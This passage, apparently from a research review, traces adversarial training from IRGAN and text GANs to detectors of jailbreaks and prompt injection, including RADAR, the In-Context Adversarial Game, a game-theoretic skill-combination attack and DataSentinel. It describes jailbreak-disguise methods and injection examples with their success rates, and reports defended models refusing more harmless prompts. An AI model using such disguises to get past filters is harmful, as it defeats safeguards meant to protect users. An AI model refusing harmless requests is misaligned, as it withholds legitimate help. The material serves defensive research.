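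The argument is plausible, but Deshpande and Khapra infer the falling difficulty from the generator's curve rather than measuring it. The same failure in a prompt detector would be easy to mistake for improvement, because the detector's training loss would fall and its accuracy on generated attacks would rise as the attacks got worse.

*Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018) uses a single model, sampling difficult negatives from the collection and then altering them to make them harder. The paper criticizes IRGAN for needing pre-training to stay stable and for using a second model, which can double the number of parameters and settings to tune.

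### A repair with proximal policy optimisation

Jain and Kamath kept the generator and tried to train it better. They found that IRGAN often got stuck at a poor solution and that the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. They suspected the long turns caused this, because each player trains against a fixed opponent during its turn.

They made three changes. The first was to update both players once on every batch of data, so that neither gets far ahead. The second was to replace the plain policy gradient with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the generator can move at a time. PPO keeps an older copy of the generator, with parameters θ′, and maximises

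$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_{\theta'}}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{p_\theta(d \mid q)}{p_{\theta'}(d \mid q)}$$

A is the document's reward minus the average reward for the query, so this objective, as written, also removes the constant baseline. The clip function keeps the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a document with an above-average reward has an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective. Raising it further does not increase the objective until the old copy is refreshed, which happens every k iterations.

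The third change was to sample documents with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the generator's scores before the softmax. This changes only the sampling, and the generator still learns from a policy gradient.

| Version | Web search, Precision@10 | Movielens, Precision@5 | InsuranceQA, first test set | InsuranceQA, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IRGAN | 0.1257 | 0.3750 | 0.6444 | 0.6111 |
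| With PPO | 0.1302 | 0.3802 | 0.6671 | 0.6397 |
| With single updates | 0.1300 | 0.3798 | 0.6733 | 0.6432 |
| With both | 0.1384 | 0.3910 | 0.7165 | 0.6784 |

Each change helped, and the two together helped more. On the first InsuranceQA test set, scored by Precision@1, the combination answered about 130 more questions correctly than the original. The results table doesn't show the effect of Gumbel-Softmax on its own.

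The baseline scores in the first row are probably copied from the 2017 paper. Jain and Kamath say that they reimplemented IRGAN and averaged every score over five runs with different seeds, but their scores for the original match the 2017 paper's to four decimal places, including the question-answering result that Deshpande and Khapra could not reproduce. Five new runs would be very unlikely to match on every measure. If the scores were copied, part of the improvement may come from the new implementation. Jain and Kamath also don't report the spread across seeds, which is the most important evidence for a claim of greater stability, and they infer better convergence from better rankings.

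Neither paper tested the other's remedy. Whether a repaired generator beats having no generator therefore remained unsettled.

### Cycling

The constant baseline and the update schedule are details of IRGAN. Two-player training also has more general weaknesses, which researchers had studied mostly in image GANs.

Ordinary training moves downhill on one fixed loss. In a game, each player's step changes the loss that the other player faces, and the two can keep undoing each other's progress. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* illustrates this with about the simplest game possible. One player controls a number x and wants to make V small, the other controls y and wants to make V large, and

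$$V(x, y) = xy$$

The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The slope of V is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a step of size h at the same moment, then

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - hy, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + hx$$

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²), wherever they start. With h = 0.1, the factor is about 1.005. After 100 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium roughly one and a half times and are 1.01^50 ≈ 1.64 times as far from it as when they began, even though both have followed their own gradients correctly.

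Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Taking turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, stops the spiral but doesn't make the players converge. If they start at a distance of 1 with h = 0.1, they stay between about 0.98 and 1.03 from the equilibrium.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same failure to converge in a minimal GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator places all its samples at a single point θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 with slope ψ. When the generator is to the right of 0, the discriminator tilts to push it left. The tilt grows until the generator reaches 0, so it is steepest just when the generator should stop. The generator overshoots, the discriminator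 tilts the other way, and the process repeats. If the two update simultaneously, they spiral outwards at any learning rate, and if they alternate, they go round in stable cycles.

Earlier proofs that GANs converge near the equilibrium assumed that the real and generated distributions both spread smoothly over the whole space of possible samples. Real images don't meet this condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. Mescheder and colleagues use a simple example to show that GANs may not converge without this assumption. Some popular remedies, including the Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, also fail to converge on that example.

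Two remedies do work there, adding random noise to the samples and penalising the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the xy game, the penalty subtracts y²/2 from the maximising player's gain. The update for y becomes y + h(x − y), and after 100 steps, players who start at x = 1 and y = 0 are less than 1% as far from the equilibrium as when they started. Mescheder and colleagues used such penalties to train generators of high-resolution images. Both remedies require inputs that can change by small amounts. Words cannot, although a designer could apply the remedies to the numerical vectors that represent words inside a model.

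*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that, in practice, GANs often move from producing one kind of sample to another without settling. In a prompt game, the equivalent would be a generator that returns to an old style of attack once the detector no longer catches it. IRGAN's published curves show a decline rather than a cycle, so there is no direct evidence that cycling was its problem.

### A discriminator that is too strong

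A discriminator that confidently rejects everything gives the generator almost no gradient, as Goodfellow and colleagues had seen early in GAN training.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that image GANs tend towards this state. Real images and generated images each occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and two such surfaces almost never coincide. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, even if the generated images look excellent, and it is flat around nearly every sample. The closer the actual discriminator comes to this perfect one, the smaller the generator's gradient:

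$$\|\text{gradient}\| < M \, \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}$$

Here ε measures how far the discriminator is from perfect, and M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. At ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 1% of M.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, and after 4,000 updates the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude.

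The log D objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used instead avoids the vanishing gradient. But in the same experiment, its gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and following them made the images much worse.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues against keeping the discriminator weak. A discriminator estimates the ratio between real and generated data correctly only when it is optimal, so the tutorial recommends an objective that still gives a usable gradient when the discriminator is strong. Yu and colleagues saw the effects of a weak discriminator when they trained SeqGAN. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator could not keep up and its rewards became misleading. Training was stable when the generator took one step at a time and the discriminator then trained on fresh examples. Keeping the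 discriminator strong also suits anyone building a detector, since they don't want to weaken it.

With a policy gradient, the generator keeps changing even when the signal disappears. In the example where D was 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the expected changes were almost zero, but single updates with the constant baseline were still as large as 0.75. The generator therefore drifts without a consistent direction, which may be one reason why a pre-trained generator would get worse instead of merely failing to improve.

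### Mode collapse

Complete collapse to a single output is rare, according to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may make many pictures of the same dog.

The tutorial suggests that generators concentrate on one output because of the order of play. In the intended game, the generator chooses its distribution first, and the discriminator then responds as well as it can. Concentrating on one output would fail because the discriminator would learn to reject it. If the discriminator moves first, the generator's best choice is whichever single output currently looks most real. Jin and colleagues' proof that IRGAN's generator should put all its probability on one item describes this second order. Gradient training doesn't clearly follow either order, but it often behaves like the second.

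Collapse can also turn into cycling. The tutorial describes an experiment in which the real data formed several separate clusters. The generator produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one. A detector paired with such a generator would train on many attacks over the whole run, but on only one kind at a time.

Researchers disagreed about the objective's role in collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou show that the log D version penalizes the generator heavily for unrealistic samples and hardly at all for leaving out parts of the data, which would encourage collapse. The tutorial, however, notes that collapse also occurs with objectives that lack this bias. It recommends giving the discriminator a whole batch of samples at once, so that it can detect when they are too alike. Another method, the unrolled GAN, trains the generator to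 account for the discriminator's next few updates. In small experiments, looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced collapse.

### Noisy rewards over long texts

SeqGAN's generator, unlike IRGAN's, makes many choices before it gets a reward. If a 20-token text fails because of one bad word, a plain policy gradient lowers the probability of all 20 choices. Training needs many samples to identify the bad choice, and longer texts require more samples.

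SeqGAN's remedy is to complete each unfinished text several times, which takes much more computation as texts get longer. With 16 completions at each position, a 20-token text requires generating about 3,000 extra tokens. A 200-token text requires about 318,000, because it has ten times as many positions and the completions are about ten times as long.

Yu and colleagues also relied on pre-training. Before adversarial training, the generator learned by maximum likelihood, the ordinary method for language models, which raises the probability of each next word in real text. To measure progress, they used a network with random parameters as the source of "real" sequences, so they could calculate how probable any generated sequence was. On a score based on this probability, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and maximum likelihood alone 9.04. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry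 to judge whether poems were written by humans. The experts said yes to 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of those from the model trained by maximum likelihood alone and 60% of the real ones.

### Text GANs against ordinary language models

Those results led to a series of text GANs, most of which reported better samples than maximum-likelihood training. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) argued that the comparisons were unfair because they measured quality and ignored variety, so a model could get an excellent score by repeating one good sentence.

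They showed this by lowering the sampling temperature of an ordinary language model, which makes it favour its most probable words. On SeqGAN's own test, where lower scores are better, this model scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 6.91 for the best GAN in the comparison. At a temperature near zero it scored 4.58, even though it produced the same sequence every time.

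Caccia and colleagues therefore varied the temperature and compared quality and variety together. On news text, they measured quality by how many of a model's five-word sequences also occurred in real news, and repetition by how many occurred in the model's other sentences. An ordinary model at a temperature of 0.8 scored 0.32 for quality and 0.41 for repetition. LeakGAN, one of the stronger text GANs, had lower quality, at 0.27, and more repetition, at 0.51. They also built a GAN that combined the best ideas from earlier ones, and gave it 300 rounds of tuning while the ordinary model got 50. The ordinary model still did better at every balance of quality and variety.

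Their other observations are more relevant to attack generators. The variety of generated text fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and most published implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse. The best GANs had long pre-training and very small learning rates, so adversarial training had changed them least. Raising the temperature during training did not help, because the generators adapted to it and produced less varied text afterwards.

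These experiments measured how well the generators imitated ordinary text, but not whether the discriminators had become good classifiers. An attack generator doesn't need to match the distribution of human writing, but it does need to produce varied attacks, and the generators in these games stopped producing varied text.

Text GANs improved later. *InitialGAN* (2022) reports the first text GAN to beat maximum likelihood without pre-training. The model was still slow to train, because its generator has to write each text one token at a time instead of processing all positions in parallel like an ordinary Transformer.

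## 2022 to 2024: Recasting the game for malicious prompts

Pre-trained language models removed one obstacle for text GANs, since a generator built from one can write fluently before adversarial training begins. The training setup still had to change before it could produce a detector of malicious prompts. Wang and colleagues described IRGAN's generator as "acting as an attacker", but it could only pick existing documents, and a wrong label could at most worsen the ranking. An attack generator writes new text, and a detector that learns from wrong labels will block ordinary requests.

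### From documents to prompts

IRGAN's parts correspond to those of a prompt game roughly as follows.

| IRGAN | Prompt detection |
|---|---|
| Query | The context in which an input arrives, or the attacker's goal |
| Document | Input text |
| Labelled relevant document | Known benign input |
| Document selected by the generator | Attack written by the generator |
| Estimated relevance | Estimated probability that the input is benign |

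IRGAN's query has a counterpart in malicious-prompt detection because the same words can be harmless in one place and malicious in another. "Forward the last three invoices to this address" is an ordinary command when the user types it into an email assistant, but an injection when it appears in the body of an incoming email.

In IRGAN, the generator and discriminator receive the same query. In a prompt game, only the generator receives the attack goal. A detector that processes each input on its own, like those in PIDS-Bench, also lacks the context, so it has less information than IRGAN's discriminator had.

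### Origin and intent

A GAN's discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or generated. If the real data included malicious prompts written by people, the discriminator would learn to accept them, and it would learn to reject harmless sentences that only the generator writes. A detector has to reject the malicious prompts and accept the harmless sentences, because it classifies text by its purpose.

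The two games should also end differently. IRGAN shares the GAN equilibrium, at which the discriminator does no better than chance and so would be useless for detecting malicious prompts.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, proved that a perfect generator can be useless to a classifier. They studied classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with K real classes and one extra class for generated images. Suppose the generator copies the real distribution exactly and the classifier has unlimited capacity. Then for any classifier that fits the labelled images as well as possible, the full game has an optimal solution that sorts the real classes in exactly the same way. This holds even if that classifier does badly on new images, so the game does not guarantee any improvement.

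Dai and colleagues instead wanted a "complement generator", whose samples fill the gaps between the real classes and push the classifier's boundaries there. *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020) also argues that the generated and real distributions must differ, but it considers filling every gap too strong a requirement. It argues that an imperfect generator will usually put some samples where they help.

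The proof doesn't carry over directly to prompts, because generated attacks belong to one of the detector's two real classes, not to an extra one. It does suggest that a detector's developer should want a generator to produce attacks close to the border with benign text, rather than copies of benign text.

### Why attacks need a validity check

The easiest way to get past a detector is to write something harmless, and a generator rewarded only for evading detection can learn to do this. Training the detector on these harmless prompts, labeled as malicious, then raises its false positive rate.

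An early text GAN showed that an unrestrained generator can make a detector much less accurate. In *Detecting Deceptive Reviews using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Aghakhani, Machiry and colleagues (2018) trained a detector of fake hotel reviews with a generator that wrote whole reviews by SeqGAN's method. When the generator copied truthful reviews and had only the detector's score to guide it, the detector's accuracy fell from 83% to about 65%.

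The full system, FakeGAN, added a second discriminator that learned to tell generated reviews from fake ones written by people. The generator was trained to satisfy both discriminators, which kept its output in the style of fake reviews. The detector then reached 89.1% accuracy, about the same as the 89.8% of an earlier classifier with ordinary supervised training. With the second discriminator, adversarial training no longer harmed the detector, but it gave no visible advantage over training without a generator. The dataset was also small, with 685 reviews of hotels in one city.

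For prompts, a designer can run each generated text on the target model and keep it only if the attack works. WARD, a guard model from 2026, has a validator that does this. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) builds a similar requirement into the attacker's loss. The first term of the loss favours wording that makes the target model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to", and the second penalises wording that the detector would flag. A search that uses only the first term produces odd text that detectors catch easily. Putting too much weight on the second could lead the search to text that no longer works as an attack.

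A detector's label depends on a prompt's intent, not on whether the attack works. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated prompt that asked for a poem ridiculing overweight people. GPT-3.5 refused because the request was too blatant. A detector should flag that prompt, but a designer who keeps only successful attacks would discard it.

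Another of their prompts asked GPT-3.5 to compare the usual safeguards in online exams with ways to exploit the system's weaknesses. The attacker wanted a guide to cheating, and the answer named several methods. A teacher could send the same prompt for good reasons, so no detector can determine the intent from the text alone.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate whether a response helped with the attacker's goal, and its ratings matched human labels 89% of the time. It accepted 12% of the unhelpful responses and rejected 9% of the helpful ones. If half of a generator's attempts fail and a validity check has these error rates, about 12% of the attacks the check lets into the training data will be harmless.

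### The objective

With these changes, IRGAN's objective becomes

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{benign}}(x \mid q)}[\log D_\phi(x \mid q)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x \mid q, m)}[\log(1 - D_\phi(x \mid q))]$$

$$\text{subject to } v(x, q, m) = 1 \text{ for every text } x \text{ that the generator can produce}$$

Here q is the context, m is the attacker's goal and x is an input text. D is the detector's estimated probability that x is benign. The validity check v equals 1 if x is a working or realistic attack in that context, and 0 otherwise.

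The first term penalises the detector for scoring benign inputs as malicious, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without this penalty, the detector could get a perfect score by flagging everything. In the second term, the generator and detector compete over whether attacks are detected, and the constraint prevents the generator from evading detection by producing harmless text.

The game for malicious prompts also reverses the order of play in IRGAN's formula, where the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. The detector now moves first, as in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, because attackers can study a detector once it is in use.

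### A worked example

Suppose that benign inputs consist of three texts, a, b and c, with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that only texts c and d work as attacks. Text c could be the question about online exams. Benign and malicious inputs arrive in equal numbers. The best detector gives each text the label of whichever class sends it more often, and its error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_x \min\big(p_{\text{benign}}(x),\, p_{\text{attack}}(x)\big)$$

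A generator with no validity check can copy the benign mix. Every text is then equally likely to come from either class, and the best detector is wrong half the time. The generator has reached the GAN equilibrium, although 80% of its "attacks" are the harmless texts a and b. The detector has also never been trained on text d. Dai and colleagues point out that the game defines a discriminator's output only where real or generated data occur, so its output for d depends on how it extrapolates.

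Now restrict the generator to working attacks, so that it sends text c with probability t and text d otherwise. The detector can always flag d, which no benign user sends. For text c it has to choose between missing the attacks, which make up 0.5t of all inputs, and flagging the benign uses, which make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its error is therefore

$$\min(0.5t,\; 0.1)$$

If a tenth of attacks use text c, the detector should let the text through, which gives an error of 5%. If more than a fifth use it, the detector should flag it, and the error stays at 10% whatever the attacker does. The validity check reduces the worst-case error from 50% to 10%.

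The detector's 10% error consists entirely of false alarms. It flags text c, which makes up a fifth of benign inputs, so its FPR is 20%. If one input in a hundred were an attack, flagging text c would produce false alarms on 19.8% of all inputs, while letting it through would give an error of at most 1%. The detector with the fewest errors would then pass text c every time, and an attacker could always succeed by using it.

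The weight λ controls this choice. For text c, the best detector's score under the full objective is

$$D(c) = \frac{0.2\lambda}{0.2\lambda + t}$$

A detector that flags texts scoring below 1/2 will flag text c at λ = 1 once t exceeds 0.2, but will never flag it at λ of 5 or more. The right λ depends on the application. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors both on how well they rank inputs and on their decisions at low false positive rates, since a detector with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts.

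Mislabelled failures harm the detector through the second term. Suppose half of the generator's output is text b, a failed attack that keeps the label "malicious", and the other half is text d. Text b makes up 50% of the generator's output but only 30% of benign inputs, so at λ = 1 the detector learns to flag it. This raises the FPR to 30% without catching any more working attacks, because flagging text d alone would catch them all.

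Even a valid generator can train the detector too narrowly. The generator scores highest under this objective by always sending text c, because text d never gets through. The detector then no longer trains on text d and could forget how to detect it unless the designer keeps older attacks in the training data.

### RADAR: a detector trained against a paraphraser

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) built RADAR, a detector of machine-written text. Such detectors often fail after another model has paraphrased the text, so Hu and colleagues trained a paraphraser and a detector against each other. GANs inspired their method, and they discuss SeqGAN as earlier work.

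RADAR labels text by its origin, human or machine, so its detector is much more like a GAN's discriminator than a malicious-prompt detector is. Training does not require checking that the label is still valid after paraphrasing, because a machine-written text remains machine-written however badly the paraphraser rewrites it.

Training begins with 160,000 human-written web documents. A language model with fixed parameters reads the first 30 tokens of each and writes its own continuation, which gives a machine-written counterpart to every human text. The paraphraser then rewrites the machine texts. Its reward is the detector's estimated probability that a person wrote the result, and it learns by PPO, with a small bonus for varied output. The detector, which outputs the probability D that a text is human, then minimises

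$$-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_{\text{human}})] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_{\text{machine}}))] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_{\text{paraphrased}}))]$$

The first term is RADAR's equivalent of the benign term. The second keeps the original machine texts in training, so the detector doesn't see only the paraphraser's latest output. Because each human text comes with two machine texts, Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to balance them. The two players alternate until the detector stops improving on validation data, and training returns the best detector found.

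Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on texts from eight language models and compared it with six other detectors. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

| Test texts | RADAR | OpenAI's classifier | Log rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.472 |
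| Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.806 | 0.209 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.857 | 0.627 | 0.426 | 0.651 |

Log rank and entropy are statistical methods that score how predictable a text is to a language model. RADAR did slightly worse than the best competing methods on the original texts but far better on texts rewritten by GPT-3.5. This is encouraging for prompt detectors because RADAR's robustness extended to a paraphraser not used in its training.

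The comparison doesn't isolate the value of adversarial training, because the rival detectors hadn't trained on paraphrases and some of RADAR's lead may come from having seen them. The detector scored 0.922 on text rewritten by RADAR's own trained paraphraser and 0.856 on the untouched originals, so rewriting made the text easier to detect. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how RADAR would perform against a new paraphraser trained specifically to beat the finished detector.

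The balance between the terms also mattered. In a test on text from one model, Vicuna, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on original texts and from 0.892 to 0.920 on texts from an unseen paraphraser. Hu and colleagues compared these settings on the evaluation data, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low FPR needed for detecting malicious prompts.

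### The In-Context Adversarial Game

Zhou and colleagues applied the contest to jailbreaks. Their attacker rewrites jailbreak prompts, and their defender rewrites the system prompt, a standing instruction that the target model reads before each user's message. Neither changes any model's parameters. The researchers took the idea from the adversarial training of classifiers and wanted a defence that would also work for closed models, which outsiders can't retrain.

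Each round starts with a set of jailbreak prompts, and the first set is 80 prompts written by people. The target model answers them, and a second language model judges which answers are harmful. The attack agent pairs each failed prompt with a similar one that succeeded, writes a rule that might explain the difference, and uses the rule to rewrite the failed prompt, with up to three tries. The attack agent also gets new prompts from AutoDAN, an existing method that evolves jailbreaks automatically.

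For each prompt that succeeded, the defence agent writes a milder version that the target model refuses, compares the two, and drafts advice that might have prevented the harmful answer. It tests the advice on the original prompt, again with up to three tries, and condenses the advice that worked into the next system prompt. It also studies 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that look dangerous, and drafts advice to keep the target model from refusing them.

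The game therefore has versions of both additions to IRGAN's objective. The judge acts as a validity check, because only prompts that produced a harmful answer reach the defence agent as attacks, and the harmless prompts act as a benign term.

Zhou and colleagues ran ten rounds. On validation prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell sharply at first and levelled off after about five. Vicuna's rate rose slightly after the third round, which they attribute to the defence shifting towards newer attacks. The table gives the average success rate of ten kinds of attack on test prompts and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model refused.

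| Target model | Attack success, no defence | Best rival instruction | Before the attack agent joined | After ten rounds | Harmless prompts refused, no defence | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.68% | 19.36% | 0.86% | 0.48% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| Mistral | 75.55% | 64.54% | 57.32% | 58.45% | 36.5% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna | 64.48% | 55.16% | 55.67% | 50.64% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
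| Llama-3 | 1.54% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 30.5% | 50.0% |

The defence worked extremely well on GPT-3.5 and much less well on Mistral and Vicuna, which Zhou and colleagues think were worse at following long safety rules. Most of the benefit came before the adversarial rounds began, when the defence agent had studied only the original human-written jailbreaks (the column headed "Before the attack agent joined"). On GPT-3.5, that alone brought the attack success rate below 1%. Ten rounds against an attacker improved the result noticeably only on Vicuna.

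Zhou and colleagues also repeated the training with three different sets of harmful questions. Ten rounds lowered the success rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points on Vicuna, 1.2 on Mistral and about 0.1 on GPT-3.5. The game itself therefore made only a small difference, although the complete method beat competing methods on most models.

A weak attacker could be worse than none. After five rounds with Llama-3 instead of GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the attack success rate was 2.75% on GPT-3.5 and 57.11% on Vicuna, both higher than before the attacker joined. The differences are small, but the result resembles the problem Deshpande and Khapra described in IRGAN, where a failing generator harmed the discriminator.

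The first system prompt also raised the share of harmless prompts that GPT-3.5 refused, from 32.5% with no defence to 65.5%. The share fell to 55.0% in later rounds, which Zhou and colleagues credit to the advice about wrongly refused prompts. The refusal rate on everyday requests is probably much lower, because XSTest is designed to provoke wrong refusals and the models' accuracy on general knowledge questions barely changed.

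RADAR trains a classifier against an opponent that learns by policy gradient, as IRGAN's generator does, but the classifier detects machine-generated text, not malicious prompts. The In-Context Adversarial Game defends against malicious prompts, but it produces an instruction for the target model without training a separate classifier or using gradients. In 2025, DataSentinel combined the two aims by training a prompt injection detector against an optimised attack.

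### A theoretical game with a limited defender

Wu and colleagues asked how such a contest should end if both sides play as well as possible. In their game, the attacker hides a goal with one or more "skills", such as metaphor, technical jargon or cooking instructions. The target model answers the disguised prompt, and a filter reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether to block them. The attacker scores 1 if the filter lets the answer through and 0 if not.

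The defender has a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among all pairings of a goal with a combination of skills. In the simplest version, giving a pair 0.4 units blocks it 40% of the time, and effort spent on one combination does nothing against any other. The attacker knows these rates and picks the least protected combination for each goal. Wu and colleagues prove that this attack does at least as well as any that uses a single fixed disguise or searches for a disguise by trial and error.

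If there are N combinations and the most common goal accounts for a share p_max of attacks, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

$$J^* = 1 - \frac{B}{N}\, p_{\max}$$

The formula follows because the attacker can choose whichever combination is weakest, so the defender has to spread its effort on a goal evenly over all N. Each unit of effort then raises the blocking rate for that goal by only 1/N, and the defender does best by putting its whole budget into the most common goal.

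Suppose attackers have six goals, the most common of which accounts for 25% of attacks, and the defender has 10 units of effort. If the attacker has ten skills and uses them one at a time, the defender can fully block the most common goal but none of the other five, so 75% of attacks succeed. If the attacker combines skills in pairs, there are 45 combinations and 94% of attacks succeed. With triples, there are 120 combinations and 98% succeed. To hold the success rate at 75%, the defender's effort would have to grow as fast as the number of combinations.

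The attacker's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that the defender's effort doesn't transfer between combinations. Wu and colleagues' general formula includes a table of transfer rates. If every rate were 1, learning to catch a goal in one disguise would mean catching it in all of them, and the same defender could block every attack with six units, one per goal. The uneven results of Fomin's and Liu's tests on unfamiliar attacks suggest that real detectors fall somewhere between no transfer and full transfer. An attack generator is useful to the extent that training on its attacks helps a detector catch others, but the simple version of the game assumes no such transfer.

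The game also has no benign inputs. Its payoff doesn't penalize false positives, so only the budget stops the defender from blocking everything. Wu and colleagues say the budget partly represents the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but a real detector can flag every input without effort. The hard inputs for a detector are texts like c in the earlier example, which both attackers and ordinary users send. The game therefore can't be used to determine what detection rate is possible at a given FPR.

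An extended version relaxes the assumptions. Effort partly transfers, and answers become less useful to the attacker as the disguise gets more elaborate, since a cheating guide written as a metaphorical poem takes work to decode. If that usefulness eventually falls to zero, the attacker does best with some finite number of skills, and a defender can concentrate on moderately complex disguises. Each addition to the defender's budget also helps less than the last.

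Wu and colleagues could compute an exact solution to their game because they reduced all prompts to a finite list of combinations. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) keeps the full space of prompts in a game where one side commits first and the other responds. It finds the overall equilibrium impossible to compute because the space is unbounded, so it uses a local version, in which the model blocks the current prompt and the attacker rarely succeeds with similar ones. A defence could reach this local equilibrium for one set of similar prompts and still be vulnerable to a different style of attack.

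Wu and colleagues propose deceiving the attacker. The defender appears to accept some attacks but returns useless answers, so the attacker mistakes a well-guarded combination for a weak one and keeps using it. The defender can then guard one decoy per goal, which would block every attack in the example with six goals. They tested this by forcing the attacker to use the best-defended combinations, which cut its success by 40% to 71%, depending on the target model. This measures the benefit of a successful deception, but not how often real attackers would be deceived.

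They also tested the attack against fixed filters on 100 harmful goals. The attack tried each skill a few times and then concentrated on whichever worked best. On GPT-4, 52% of its prompts got a useful answer past the filter, compared with 31% for the best earlier method. On GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 20% with two skills to 31% with five and 45% with ten, which fits the prediction that having more ways to disguise a prompt helps the attacker. Combining skills in pairs raised the rate only to 50%, although ten skills make 45 pairs.

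## 2025: DataSentinel, a detector trained against an optimised attack

DataSentinel detects prompt injections with a language model deliberately made easy to divert. It builds on an older method called known-answer detection. Liu and colleagues, who presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, trained the model against attacks optimised to get past it. This training produces a detector of malicious prompts, whereas RADAR's game produced a detector of machine-written text and the In-Context Adversarial Game produced a system prompt.

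### Known-answer detection

An injection makes a model drop one instruction and follow another. Known-answer detection tests for this with an instruction whose correct result the developer knows in advance. The developer gives a separate detection model a secret key and the data to be checked, and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the data. The data passes if the reply contains the key; otherwise, something in the data probably overrode the instruction, so the detector flags the data.

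Suppose an application summarises hotel reviews. Before a review reaches the main model, the detector sends it to a detection model, preceded by an instruction such as "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text", where the key is seven random characters. If the review only complains about a noisy lift, the detection model should repeat the key. But if the review ends with an order to write an advertisement for a rival hotel, the detection model may write the advertisement and omit the key.

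The method needs no training or list of known attacks because it detects an injection by its effect rather than its wording. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), which shares four authors with DataSentinel, compared the method with four other detection methods. The tests covered seven application tasks: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, filtering spam and summarising. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the seven tasks.

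| Method | What it checks | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Whether the whole text is unusually hard to predict | 0.77–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Windowed perplexity | Whether any stretch of it is | 0.40–0.99 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Direct question | Whether GPT-4 would let the text through | 0.00 | 0.15–0.93 |
| Response check | Whether the main model's answer fits its task | 0.15–1.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
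| Known answer | Whether GPT-4 still repeats the key | 0.00–0.12 | 0.00–0.07 |

Known-answer detection was clearly the best of the five, but these false negative rates are for a single attack that combined several hand-written tricks. Some simpler attacks were harder to catch. When the application's task was grammar correction, the detector missed 53% of undisguised injections and 86% of those that began with a fake answer to the original task. Most of the missed attacks still worked. In the second group, 93% of the main model's outputs matched what the injected instruction would have produced by itself.

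An injection can evidently stop a model from correcting grammar but not from repeating a key. The 2023 benchmark therefore called for a detection prompt that injected instructions would easily overwrite. It also left open how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

### Making the detection model easier to divert

Liu and colleagues tackled both problems by fine-tuning the detection model to repeat the key when the data is clean and not to repeat it when the data contains an injection. This reverses the usual practice of fine-tuning models to resist injected instructions.

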